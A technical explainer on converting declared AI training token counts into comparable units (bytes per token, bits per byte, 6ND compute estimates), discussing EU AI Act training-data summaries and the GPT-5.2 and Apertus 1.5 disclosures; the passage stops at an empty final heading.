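# Comparing Declared Training Token Counts Across Tokenizers and Modalities

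## Tokens, bytes and training compute

A language model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time, and developers usually state the amount of training data as a number of tokens. From that number and the model's size, an outsider can estimate how much computation the training took and, more roughly, how good the model should be.

Matching token counts are not enough to show that two models of the same size are likely to be equally capable. Two developers could each truthfully declare 15 trillion training tokens even if one developer's tokens held a quarter more text than the other's and one developer had filled a fifth of the count with pieces of images.

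### How text becomes tokens

A tokenizer cuts data into tokens. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, describe it as a learned conversion between characters and ID numbers. Each number points to an entry in a vocabulary, which lists every token the model can read or produce. Vocabularies differ between model families. Among the tokenizers the paper compares, the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes anywhere from 4 tokens (the Fuyu model) to 9 (early Llama models).

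The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to words. It starts from single characters or bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each round adds one entry, so the size of the final vocabulary is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. The Llama 3 tokenizer has about 128,000 entries.

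An invented example shows how much depends on the text that supplies the counts. Take two tokenizers, each with the 256 possible bytes as its starting set and each allowed two merges inside words. One learns from "low low lot lower". There "l" and "o" stand together four times, more than any other pair, so "lo" becomes a symbol; "lo" and "w" then form the commonest pair, which gives "low". The other learns from "newer tower her", where the same counting produces "er" and then "wer". Now give both of them the string "lower low":

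- low | e | r | (space) | low: 5 tokens
- l | o | wer | (space) | l | o | w: 7 tokens

One count is 40% higher even though the algorithm, vocabulary size and string are the same. Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges on far larger texts, so the gaps on ordinary English are smaller. Taylor and McCoy, who built a benchmark that corrects for differences between tokenizers, got 288,768 tokens from one test text with Llama 3's tokenizer and 328,704 with Mixtral's.

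### Characters and bytes

A fair comparison needs a measure of text that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters or bytes. Roberts and colleagues count characters as Unicode code points, the numbered entries in the universal character list. They avoid bytes because a byte count depends on how the characters are encoded, but this matters little when nearly everyone uses the same encoding, UTF-8. It stores a character in one to four bytes: one for an unaccented English letter, two for "ï" or a Russian letter, three for most Chinese characters and four for most emoji. The word "naïve" therefore has five characters and six bytes.

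Bytes per token (T) is the number of UTF-8 bytes in a stated body of text divided by the number of tokens a tokenizer produces from it. For example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a dataset of 96 GB of text that came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. A text's UTF-8 byte count doesn't depend on the developer's choice of tokenizer, but it is also an imperfect measure of content because some languages need more bytes to express the same thing.

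### Counting the operations

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense transformer, meaning a model of the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens.

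*CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weights model for code, derives the factor of 6 by counting multiplications and additions. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N per token for a model with N weights. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. The total is therefore about 6N operations per token.

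For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. *CWM* estimates the compute for attention at 6SdL per token, where S is the sequence length in tokens, d the model's width and L the number of layers. If the invented model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention adds about 8% to the 6N figure at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens and more than doubles it at 131,072. Leaving the term out is therefore reasonable for a developer who trained mostly on short sequences, but not for one who did a lot of long-context training.

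For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the parameters used for each token, which for Llama 4 Scout is about 17 billion of roughly 109 billion. The tokenizer also affects N, because a bigger vocabulary needs a bigger embedding table, though Kaplan and colleagues leave that table out of N. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) analyses a set of models in which the same 24-layer network has between 0.98 and 1.60 billion parameters, depending on which of 85 tokenizers it uses. The relative difference would be much smaller at 70 billion parameters.

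### From a declared N and D to a prediction

A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, so that they can predict a model's loss from its size and its data. Loss is the average prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over the text. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues' fit, with their constants filled in, is

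L = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

For 1.5 billion parameters and 22.9 billion tokens, about the largest values Kaplan and colleagues used, their equation predicts a loss of 2.37 nats per token. With half the data, it predicts 2.43. Applying the equation to the 70-billion-parameter model would mean extrapolating almost fiftyfold in parameters and 650-fold in data, so anyone judging a current model needs a more recent law. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that the constants that scale N and D depend on the vocabulary and the tokenization, and a newer fit doesn't change that. A law that one laboratory fitted in its own tokens will give a wrong answer for another laboratory's 15 trillion tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds that the best amount of data for a given model size holds steady in bytes rather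 than in tokens.

Inferring capability from loss is less reliable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. The base model's tokenizer-corrected loss and the release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. But at a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the open-weight frontier. Most of that rise probably came from improvements outside pretraining, mainly in the later stage that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, which a pretraining token count doesn't measure.

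### Why loss per token misleads

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing developers by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss per token) and using the comparison to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected the same day that Anthropic's tokenizer makes many more tokens per word. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, so outsiders now have two curves they may be tempted to compare directly.

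Loss per token depends on the tokenizer because it is a model's total loss on a text divided by the number of tokens. A tokenizer that splits the text into smaller pieces gives the model more predictions to make, but most of them are easier, since the end of a word is usually predictable from its beginning. If two models predict a text equally well, their total loss is the same, but the one that uses more tokens has a lower loss per token. For example, if one model has a loss of 0.84 nats per token, an equally good model that uses 20% more tokens will have a loss of 0.70.

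Schaeffer and Koyejo give a cleaner demonstration with models that have learned nothing. Such a model spreads its probability evenly over all V entries in the vocabulary, so its loss is log V on every token. That is 10.4 nats with 32,000 entries and 11.8 with 128,000, so the model with the smaller vocabulary has a lower loss even though both are useless. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar script into bytes, and the loss per token drops for a language the model doesn't know at all.

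A change of tokenizer can also make one developer's models harder to compare over time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer adopted with GPT-4o. If it doesn't, comparisons between GPT-4 and later models are inaccurate. The curve's most striking feature, a sharp bend, should be unaffected, because *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates it to February 2026, well after GPT-4o. A tokenizer could explain the bend only if OpenAI had switched again.

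### Bits per byte

The standard remedy is to divide the total loss by the bytes in the text, which *Objective vs. Search* (2026) recommends because the byte count is the same for every tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from an ordinary loss figure:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token in nats / ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, turns nats into bits. Tokens divided by bytes is just 1/T, so a reader who has the loss per token and the bytes per token on the same test text can do the whole calculation. With invented figures:

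| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test text, bytes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bytes per token (T) | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per token, nats | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Total loss, nats | 500,000 | 480,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A looks better per token but is worse at predicting the text. This also happens with real models. Taylor and McCoy measured a perplexity of 4.10 for Mixtral 8x7B and 4.74 for Gemma 3 27B, which made Mixtral look clearly better. When they restated both in Llama 3's tokens, Gemma was slightly better, at 4.90 to Mixtral's 4.99.

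Bits per byte is a common metric, but it still depends partly on the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls it tokenization-agnostic and says that lm-eval, a widely used evaluation program, reports it by default. Schaeffer and Koyejo, however, show that untrained models with different vocabulary sizes get different scores. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 scores best before any training, because the tokenizer has already captured which strings are common.

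They also find that bits per byte is a weak predictor of task scores when only the tokenizer differs. Across the 85 versions of that 24-layer network, the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score ran from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics, where a strong link would be close to −1. Part of the reason is that, on a multiple-choice question, the bits reflect both how likely a model is to reply with one of the listed options at all and how likely it is to pick the right one among them, while accuracy depends only on the picking. In 49 released models, a change of tokenizer mostly affected the part that doesn't bear on accuracy. These models were small and differed little, whereas Ivanov's ran from 8 billion parameters to a trillion. A wide gap in bits per byte probably reflects a difference in capability, but a narrow one between models with different tokenizers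 may not.

### Tokens that differ in size and tokens that differ in kind

Converting declared text token counts to bytes makes it possible to compare them across tokenizers. If the two rivals from the opening average 4 and 5 bytes per token on their training data, their 15 trillion tokens equal 60 and 75 trillion bytes of text, respectively.

The compute figure needs no correction for the tokenizer, because 6ND gives the number of operations performed, however much text each token represents. Both developers trained 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, so 6ND correctly gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each. If the developer with the coarser tokenizer trained on the same 60 trillion bytes as its rival, its token count would fall to 12 trillion and its compute to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would be a real saving, since the machines would do a fifth less arithmetic over the same text.

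Token counts are also harder to compare when they include images, audio or video. Suppose 3 trillion of one developer's 15 trillion tokens are pieces of images. The main model still uses about 6N operations on each of them, so the compute total holds, apart from any separate network that prepares the images. But image tokens contain no text, so they can't be converted to bytes of text, and the size of the image files is no substitute. Only experiments can show how much those 3 trillion tokens affected the model's ability with text.

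## What developers declare now, and in which units

A reader needs the tokenizer's bytes per token to convert a declared token count to bytes. Estimating training compute requires the model's parameter count and the number of tokens from every modality (text, image, audio or video). Developers who offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must now publish some information about the size of their training data, but the required figures are too coarse for either calculation. Some developers publish more than is required, which can let rivals infer a good deal.

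### Size ranges in the EU's public summary

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires these developers to publish a summary of their training data. They do this by filling in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, where they tick one of three size ranges for each modality:

| Modality | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
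|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Image | under 1 million images | 1 million to 1 billion images | over 1 billion images |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

For text, developers can instead give an approximate size "in a different measurement unit". A developer could therefore state the size in bytes, and readers wouldn't need to know anything about its tokenizer.

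The ranges are very wide, and the highest starts too low to separate a leading model from a tiny one. The top of the middle range for text is 10,000 times the bottom, and the highest range has no upper limit. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a public dataset compiled from completed summaries, places both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the highest range for text. OpenAI selected the same range for GPT-5.2. A language model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, one of the unnamed examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), would also belong there.

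The European Commission kept the ranges broad on purpose. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes them as part of a balance between transparency and protecting trade secrets. Developers add up the data from all sources and every stage of training, so a ticked box doesn't show how much text went into pretraining and how much into later stages. They may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate.

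Another gap is that developers should apparently count each text once, however many times they train on it, because the size fields cover the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". Compute depends on the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, which is the D in 6ND. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer had 61 billion tokens of text and trained a model on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Since 61 billion falls in the middle range and 10 trillion is at its upper edge, the developer could tick the same box for either number.

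### Information about the tokenizer is optional

In September 2024, before the Commission settled on its template, the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published a more demanding one. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) proposed that developers state the size of the datasets in gigabytes and the total number of tokens, with information about the tokenization process "for better comparability".

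For text, a reader could have calculated bytes per token from the token count and the gigabytes, provided both figures described the same uncompressed text. In a mixed dataset, the reader would also have had to separate the text from the image files, which take up far more space. The blueprint would have helped, because it called for the size and modality of each dataset.

The final template requires neither the gigabytes nor the tokenization details. It has an optional comments box for describing how developers compressed or tokenized the data to calculate its size, and the sampling rate they used for audio or video. The think tank Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that broad ranges had replaced the precise figures it had proposed. The European Commission seems to have kept the template, since its web page still offered the version of 24 July 2025 in late August 2026.

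### More exact figures for regulators

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also keep a *Model Documentation Form*, which regulators can ask to see. It has a field for the number of "data points" in the training, testing and validation data, together with a definition of the unit. Its example units include tokens, documents, images, hours of video and frames.

The EU's AI Office gets the training token count to at least two significant figures, national authorities get it to at least one, and companies that build products on the model don't get it at all. If a developer trained on 16 trillion tokens, the AI Office would see 1.6 × 10¹³, which could be anything from 15.5 to 16.5 trillion. A national authority might see only 2 × 10¹³, which could be anything from 15 to 25 trillion.

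Rounding a count to two significant figures changes it by at most 5%. The choice of tokenizer can change it more. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 14% more tokens than Llama 3's from the same test text. A developer can probably satisfy the request for a definition of the unit by writing "tokens", since that is one of the form's examples. Tokenizing is also an example in the data processing field, so some developers may describe their tokenizer there, but they don't have to give its bytes per token.

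The AI Office still knows much more than the public, because the form also gives it the parameter count and the training compute, each to two significant figures, so it can check whether the numbers are consistent. For example, a hypothetical developer might report 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion text tokens and 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The text accounts for 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving 2.7 × 10²⁴ unexplained. The difference might come from images, repeated text, long sequences or the generation of synthetic data. If the developer counted its images as images, the form wouldn't show how many tokens they became, and the AI Office would have to ask the developer.

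### Two completed summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives little more than the minimum. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of models with openly available weights and training data, and contains much more information that a rival could use. Both date from July 2026.

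| | GPT-5.2 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | over 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Images | over 1 billion | 1 million to 1 billion |
| Audio | over 1 million hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | none |
| Tokenizer used for the count | not stated | Apertus tokenizer, built on Mistral v3 (tekken) |
| Parameters | not stated | 8 billion or 70 billion, from the model names |

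A rival can derive only a lower limit on the text data from OpenAI's figures, and only in the tokens of an unnamed tokenizer. Readers can't tell whether GPT-5.2 was trained on more text than Apertus 1.5, because "over 10 trillion" could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. Without a parameter count, a rival can't use the lower limit to estimate compute either. Video is the only modality with an upper limit.

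The audio and video hours are especially hard to interpret. OpenAI writes that it represented the audio "in part through transcripts", and the video in part through transcripts, captions or metadata. A model trained on the transcript of a recording processes text instead of sound, so an hour in the audio row may have produced thousands of audio tokens or none. OpenAI doesn't say what proportion of the hours it represented this way, or whether it also counted the transcripts as text.

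If it did count them twice, the effect on the text total was probably small. At an assumed 150 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, an hour of speech is about 12,000 text tokens. A million hours would add 12 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of 10 trillion. Transcripts would make up a tenth of a 10-trillion-token total only if OpenAI had transcribed roughly 100 million hours. The width of the range therefore matters far more for the text figure than any double counting. The transcripts are a serious problem for the audio and video figures, because the hours no longer show how much sound or video the model processed.

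A rival can do much more with the Apertus summary. The Institute ticked the highest range for text but also wrote "17 trillion tokens" in the space for another unit. It used the comments box to name the tokenizer behind its data statistics. If each model processed the full 17 trillion tokens once, the 6ND formula gives these estimates for the text:

- Apertus 1.5 70B: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
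- Apertus 1.5 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Because the models are openly available, a rival can also run the tokenizer on its own text and measure the bytes per token. If the result were 4 (an invented figure), the 17 trillion tokens would hold 68 trillion bytes. The Apertus data covers more than 1,000 languages, so a measurement on English alone could be well off. The Institute names its main datasets and links to a full list, so given enough time, a rival could sample the training data instead.

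According to the summary, the Institute removed the prediction target from one token in 50, on average, to stop the model from memorizing long passages. About 0.34 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens therefore served only as context for later predictions. The model still had to process them, so removing the targets had almost no effect on the compute.

The token counts for images and audio remain unclear because the range for images spans a factor of 1,000 and the Institute does not give the number of tokens per image or per hour of audio. A rival can narrow the range a little by looking up the named datasets. Four of them have stated sizes of 12, 25, 85 and 100 million images, or 222 million in total, although the Institute used only part of at least one. The Institute also lists a dataset of about a billion images, but it probably used only some of them, since it ticked the range that ends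 at 1 billion. These figures are not enough to calculate the multimodal ratio (r), the number of tokens in the multimodal data divided by the number in the text-only data. The compute figures above are therefore estimates for text alone, and the true totals are higher by an unknown amount.

### How completely developers fill in the size fields

The best evidence comes from researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored five summaries that they had found by January 2026. For each one, they worked through a list of up to 242 questions. (Gahntz was also a co-author of the 2024 blueprint.)

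Data size belongs to the part of the template called "General information". The completeness scores for that part were:

| Model | Completeness of "General information" |
|---|---|
| Bielik v3 11B | 87% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 83% |
| Apertus (first version) | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 79% |
| Bria 3.2 | 60% |

These scores also cover contact details, release dates, languages and types of content, so they don't show how well developers filled in the size fields. A complete size field also isn't necessarily useful, because a developer can get full marks for completeness on the main size question by ticking one box per modality or giving an approximate size. The separate question on whether the developer explained its tokenization has a weight of 2, compared with 10 for the question on whether it described its types of content, so a developer loses very little by leaving the tokenizer out.

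The AI Accountability Lab's later *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, which covers 64 summaries, gives the general information for GPT-5.2 a transparency score of 66 out of 100 and that for Apertus 1.5 a score of 68. Despite the similar scores, readers can estimate both text in bytes and compute from the Apertus summary, but neither from OpenAI's. The Lab designed its scores mainly to show whether copyright holders and others can use the summaries to exercise their rights, so anyone comparing amounts of data needs the size fields rather than the scores.

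The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks compliance, lists 80 summaries the group has found and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one. The models without one include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### How the Commission calculates compute

The AI Act attaches extra duties to models above certain levels of training compute, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how developers should estimate it. For dense transformers, the European Commission uses C ≈ 6PD, which is the same as 6ND with P for the number of parameters. It applies the formula to six language models without naming them:

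| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.66 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| G | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ |

The Commission doesn't adjust for the tokenizer, and calculating compute doesn't require it. But readers can be misled if they treat the table's token column as a measure of text. For example, Model F has 20% more training tokens than Model G. If F's tokens held 4 bytes each and G's held 5 (both invented figures), F would have processed 48 trillion bytes and G 50 trillion. Model G's developer also repeated 61 billion tokens 164 times, so G had far less distinct text than F in any case.

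Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This method needs no token count, and token counts derived from its results are unreliable. For Model H, which has 1 billion parameters, the Commission takes 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, assumes that they ran at half their peak speed and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 6P gives 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest count in the table. The chips probably ran well below half their peak speed, or the hours included work other than the model's own training passes.

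The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer reports 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from 4.4 to 8.2 × 10²⁴, so the actual compute of two developers who report the same number could differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

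That margin is large enough to hide substantial non-text training. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model forgot to count the 3 trillion image tokens among its 15 trillion training tokens, it would report 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴. The error, 25% of the reported figure, is within the margin. The Commission expects developers to count all the compute that goes directly into updating the model's parameters, so deliberately leaving out the images would break the guidelines. But an outsider couldn't detect the omission from the total alone.

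Two compute figures may also cover different work. For most models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. To decide whether a model belongs to the most heavily regulated class, which starts at a presumed 10²⁵ FLOP, developers count cumulative compute. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples they discarded. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples with a model the same size as the one it is training, and keeps 10. At 2N operations per forward pass, generating ten tokens for each one kept takes 20N operations, and training on the kept token takes another 6N. The cumulative figure for this data is 26N per training token, more than four times the 6N that 6ND gives.

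The Commission's test for when a developer can leave out the compute for attention is too lenient. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the formula suits a dense model whose parameter count is much larger than one-twelfth of its context length in tokens. A model with a billion parameters passes this test unless its context is billions of tokens long. The 70-billion-parameter example passes easily at 131,072 tokens, even though attention more than doubles its compute at that length.

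The test would work if it used the model's width (d) instead of its parameter count (N). A standard transformer with L layers has roughly 12Ld² parameters, so the attention term, 6SdL, is small compared with 6N only when d is much larger than S/12, where S is the sequence length. At a sequence length of 131,072, S/12 is about 10,900. The example model has a width of 8,192, so it would fail the test, and its developer would know to add the attention term before declaring a total.

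## Converting text tokens into a common unit

Multiplying a token count by bytes per token (T) converts it to bytes. T depends on the text as well as the tokenizer, so a developer who declares "4.6 bytes per token" has to say which text the figure applies to.

### Measuring bytes per token

The measurement takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference corpus (a fixed, public body of text) with a separate part for each kind of text in the training data, such as English prose, code and each major language.
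2. Run the tokenizer on each part and count the tokens, leaving out special ones such as end-of-document markers, which hold no text.
3. Divide each part's UTF-8 bytes by its tokens.
4. Average the results, giving each kind of text the weight it has in the training data.

Bytes per token must be measured on the same corpus for every tokenizer, because the ratio varies even between English corpora. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured 4.57 bytes per token for Llama 3's tokenizer on DCLM, a large collection of plain English text. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, measured 5.15 for the same tokenizer on English Wikipedia articles, and 5.19 for Gemma 2's. If Meta had measured on DCLM and Google on Wikipedia, Gemma's tokens would seem to hold 14% more text than Llama's, although the difference on the same articles is less than 1%.

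A developer could count the bytes of its own training text instead of using a reference corpus. That would be more accurate, but nobody outside the company could check it. If the reference corpus is public, anyone who can run the tokenizer can reproduce the byte and token counts.

In the third step, dividing total bytes by total tokens is safer than averaging the ratios of many samples. If two samples of 1,000 bytes each come to 200 and 500 tokens, their ratios are 5 and 2 bytes per token, which average 3.5. Dividing the combined 2,000 bytes by 700 tokens gives 2.86. Using the average would overstate the amount of text in a declared token count by 22%.

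### How much the figure varies

Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, on eight kinds of text: essays, technical papers, web pages, Python code, financial tables, digits of pi, emojis and random identifiers made of letters and digits. They drew 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters from each kind and averaged the number of characters per token.

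On most kinds of text, the tokenizer with the most characters per token had about 20 to 50% more than the one with the fewest. On digits and emojis, it had twice as many. The kind of text mattered even more than the choice of tokenizer. For most of the tokenizers, essays and code had nearly ten times as many characters per token as emojis. Even within ordinary written language, essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers.

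The gap is tenfold partly because it is measured in characters. Most emojis take four bytes and an English letter takes one, so in bytes per token the gap would be only about two- or threefold. Emojis are also a tiny part of any training set, so the differences between prose and code, and between languages, matter much more for a declaration.

The popular rule that a token is about 0.75 English words can't replace measurement. Roberts and colleagues found that Claude's and Gemini's tokenizers average well above 0.75 words per token on the 5,000 most common English words. DeepSeek's and Mistral's tokenizers average closer to 0.6 on the 10,000 most common. On words drawn at random from a dictionary, the average drops to 0.35–0.45.

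Many recent tokenizers average a similar number of bytes per token on English prose. Chiu's figures range from 4.28 for Llama 2 (32,000 vocabulary entries) to 5.19 for Gemma 2 (256,000 entries), but every tokenizer in the comparison with at least 100,000 entries falls between 4.97 and 5.19. Two developers who trained mainly on English with tokenizers like these larger ones could compare their token counts directly with an error of less than 5%.

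SuperBPE, which lets a token span several words, is an exception. It averages 6.16 bytes per token in Limisiewicz and colleagues' measurements, 35% more than Llama 3's tokenizer on the same text. Anthropic's recent tokenizers are also exceptions, but they put less text in each token.

Tokenizers that give similar results on English may differ on other text. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) finds that tokenizers rely heavily on the properties of the text they were trained on and can compress text that doesn't resemble it much worse. This is the main reason to measure each kind of text separately.

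### Weighting by the training mixture

The average for a whole training set is its total bytes divided by its total tokens. If the set contains D₁ tokens of one kind at T₁ bytes per token, D₂ tokens of another at T₂, and so on, then

T = (D₁T₁ + D₂T₂ + …) / (D₁ + D₂ + …) = p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + …

where p₁ and p₂ are each kind's share of the tokens. This is an ordinary weighted average.

Some developers know their mixture by bytes instead. If a kind of text has a share q₁ of the total bytes B, it produces q₁B/T₁ tokens. Adding up the tokens and dividing B by the sum gives

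T = 1 / (q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + …)

which is a weighted harmonic mean.

Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, provides real figures for an example. For o200k_base, a tokenizer that OpenAI released with about 200,000 entries, the paper reports 4.97 bytes per token on English and 3.21 on code. Take an invented training set of 15 trillion tokens that is 80% English and 20% code:

| | 80/20 by tokens | 80/20 by bytes |
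|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.8 × 4.97 + 0.2 × 3.21 | 1 / (0.8/4.97 + 0.2/3.21) |
| Bytes per token | 4.62 | 4.48 |
| Text in 15 trillion tokens | 69.3 trillion bytes | 67.2 trillion bytes |

Using the wrong average here causes an error of only 3%, because English and code have fairly similar numbers of bytes per token. The error grows when one kind of text produces far more tokens per byte than another. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, is an extreme case. Mistral's Tekken tokenizer has no vocabulary entries for Odia letters, so it encodes each letter as three single-byte tokens. Based on the file sizes and token totals in Shravan's paper, Tekken averages 1.02 bytes per token on Odia and 4.78 on English. For a dataset that is half English and half Odia by bytes, the correct average is 1.68. An ordinary average would give 2.90, more than 70% too high.

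A rival would need to know the language mixture to estimate closely how much text the 17 trillion tokens declared for Apertus 1.5 represent. The model's tokenizer builds on Tekken, and at Tekken's rates, 17 trillion tokens would be 81 trillion bytes of English, 112 trillion bytes of Hindi or 17 trillion bytes of Odia.

When the average bytes per token is weighted by each data type's share of the tokens, those shares must describe the same count as the token total. Suppose a developer trains once on 12 trillion tokens of English and three times on 1 trillion tokens of code. Code makes up 20% of the 15 trillion tokens processed, but only 8% of the 13 trillion distinct tokens. The average is 4.62 bytes per token for the tokens processed and 4.83 for the distinct tokens.

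Developers also need to check that published figures are in bytes. Shravan's English and code figures come from a comparison labeled "bytes-per-token", but they are almost certainly characters per token. The same comparison lists 0.55 for Llama 3.1's tokenizer on Indian scripts, which can't be in bytes because every token in a tokenizer of this kind holds at least one byte. The code and mathematics figures also match the tokens per character that Shravan reports elsewhere in the paper. The mistake hardly affects English or code, where nearly every character is a single byte, but for Hindi it would make the converted amount of text less than half the correct amount.

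### Restating counts in a reference tokenizer's tokens

Many readers think in tokens and most scaling laws use them, so a declarer can restate the size of its training data in the tokens of one public tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues did something similar for context limits, the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once.

They multiplied each model's token limit by its characters per token on a given kind of text, then divided the result by the characters per token of Llama 3's tokenizer on essays. For example, a hypothetical model with a limit of 1 million tokens and 3.2 characters per token on code can hold 3.2 million characters of code. If Llama 3's tokenizer averages 4.8 characters per token on essays, the restated limit is about 667,000 tokens. For almost all kinds of text they tested, the restated limits were far below the advertised ones, because essays average more characters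 per token than most other text.

The same method works for training data, but "Llama 3 tokens" could mean two things. A declarer could divide all its text by one fixed rate, as Roberts and colleagues did, or use the reference tokenizer's own rate for each kind of text. The invented dataset above has 12 trillion English tokens and 3 trillion code tokens from o200k_base. Shravan's figures for Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which is the same as Llama 3's, are 4.99 on English and 3.27 on code.

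- Fixed English rate: 69.3 trillion bytes / 4.99 = 13.9 trillion tokens
- Separate rates: (12 × 4.97 / 4.99) + (3 × 3.21 / 3.27) = 14.9 trillion tokens

The fixed rate divides a count of bytes or characters by a constant. The result is a familiar-looking number, but it adds no information to the original count. The separate rates estimate how many tokens the reference tokenizer would produce, so they are the right choice for a scaling law fitted in that tokenizer's tokens.

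Separate rates also build the reference tokenizer's weaknesses into the converted counts. Shravan's Odia text takes up 1.00 GB, which is 228 million tokens with Shravan's own tokenizer and 984 million with Tekken. If Tekken were the reference, a developer with a good Odia tokenizer would have to report more than four times as many tokens as its model processed. A reader might think the model was trained on a lot of Odia, when the count was high only because Tekken compresses Odia poorly. Roberts and colleagues call their choice of Llama 3 arbitrary, which is fair for English, but the choice matters a lot for languages that a tokenizer covers badly.

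### Why bytes are not neutral between languages

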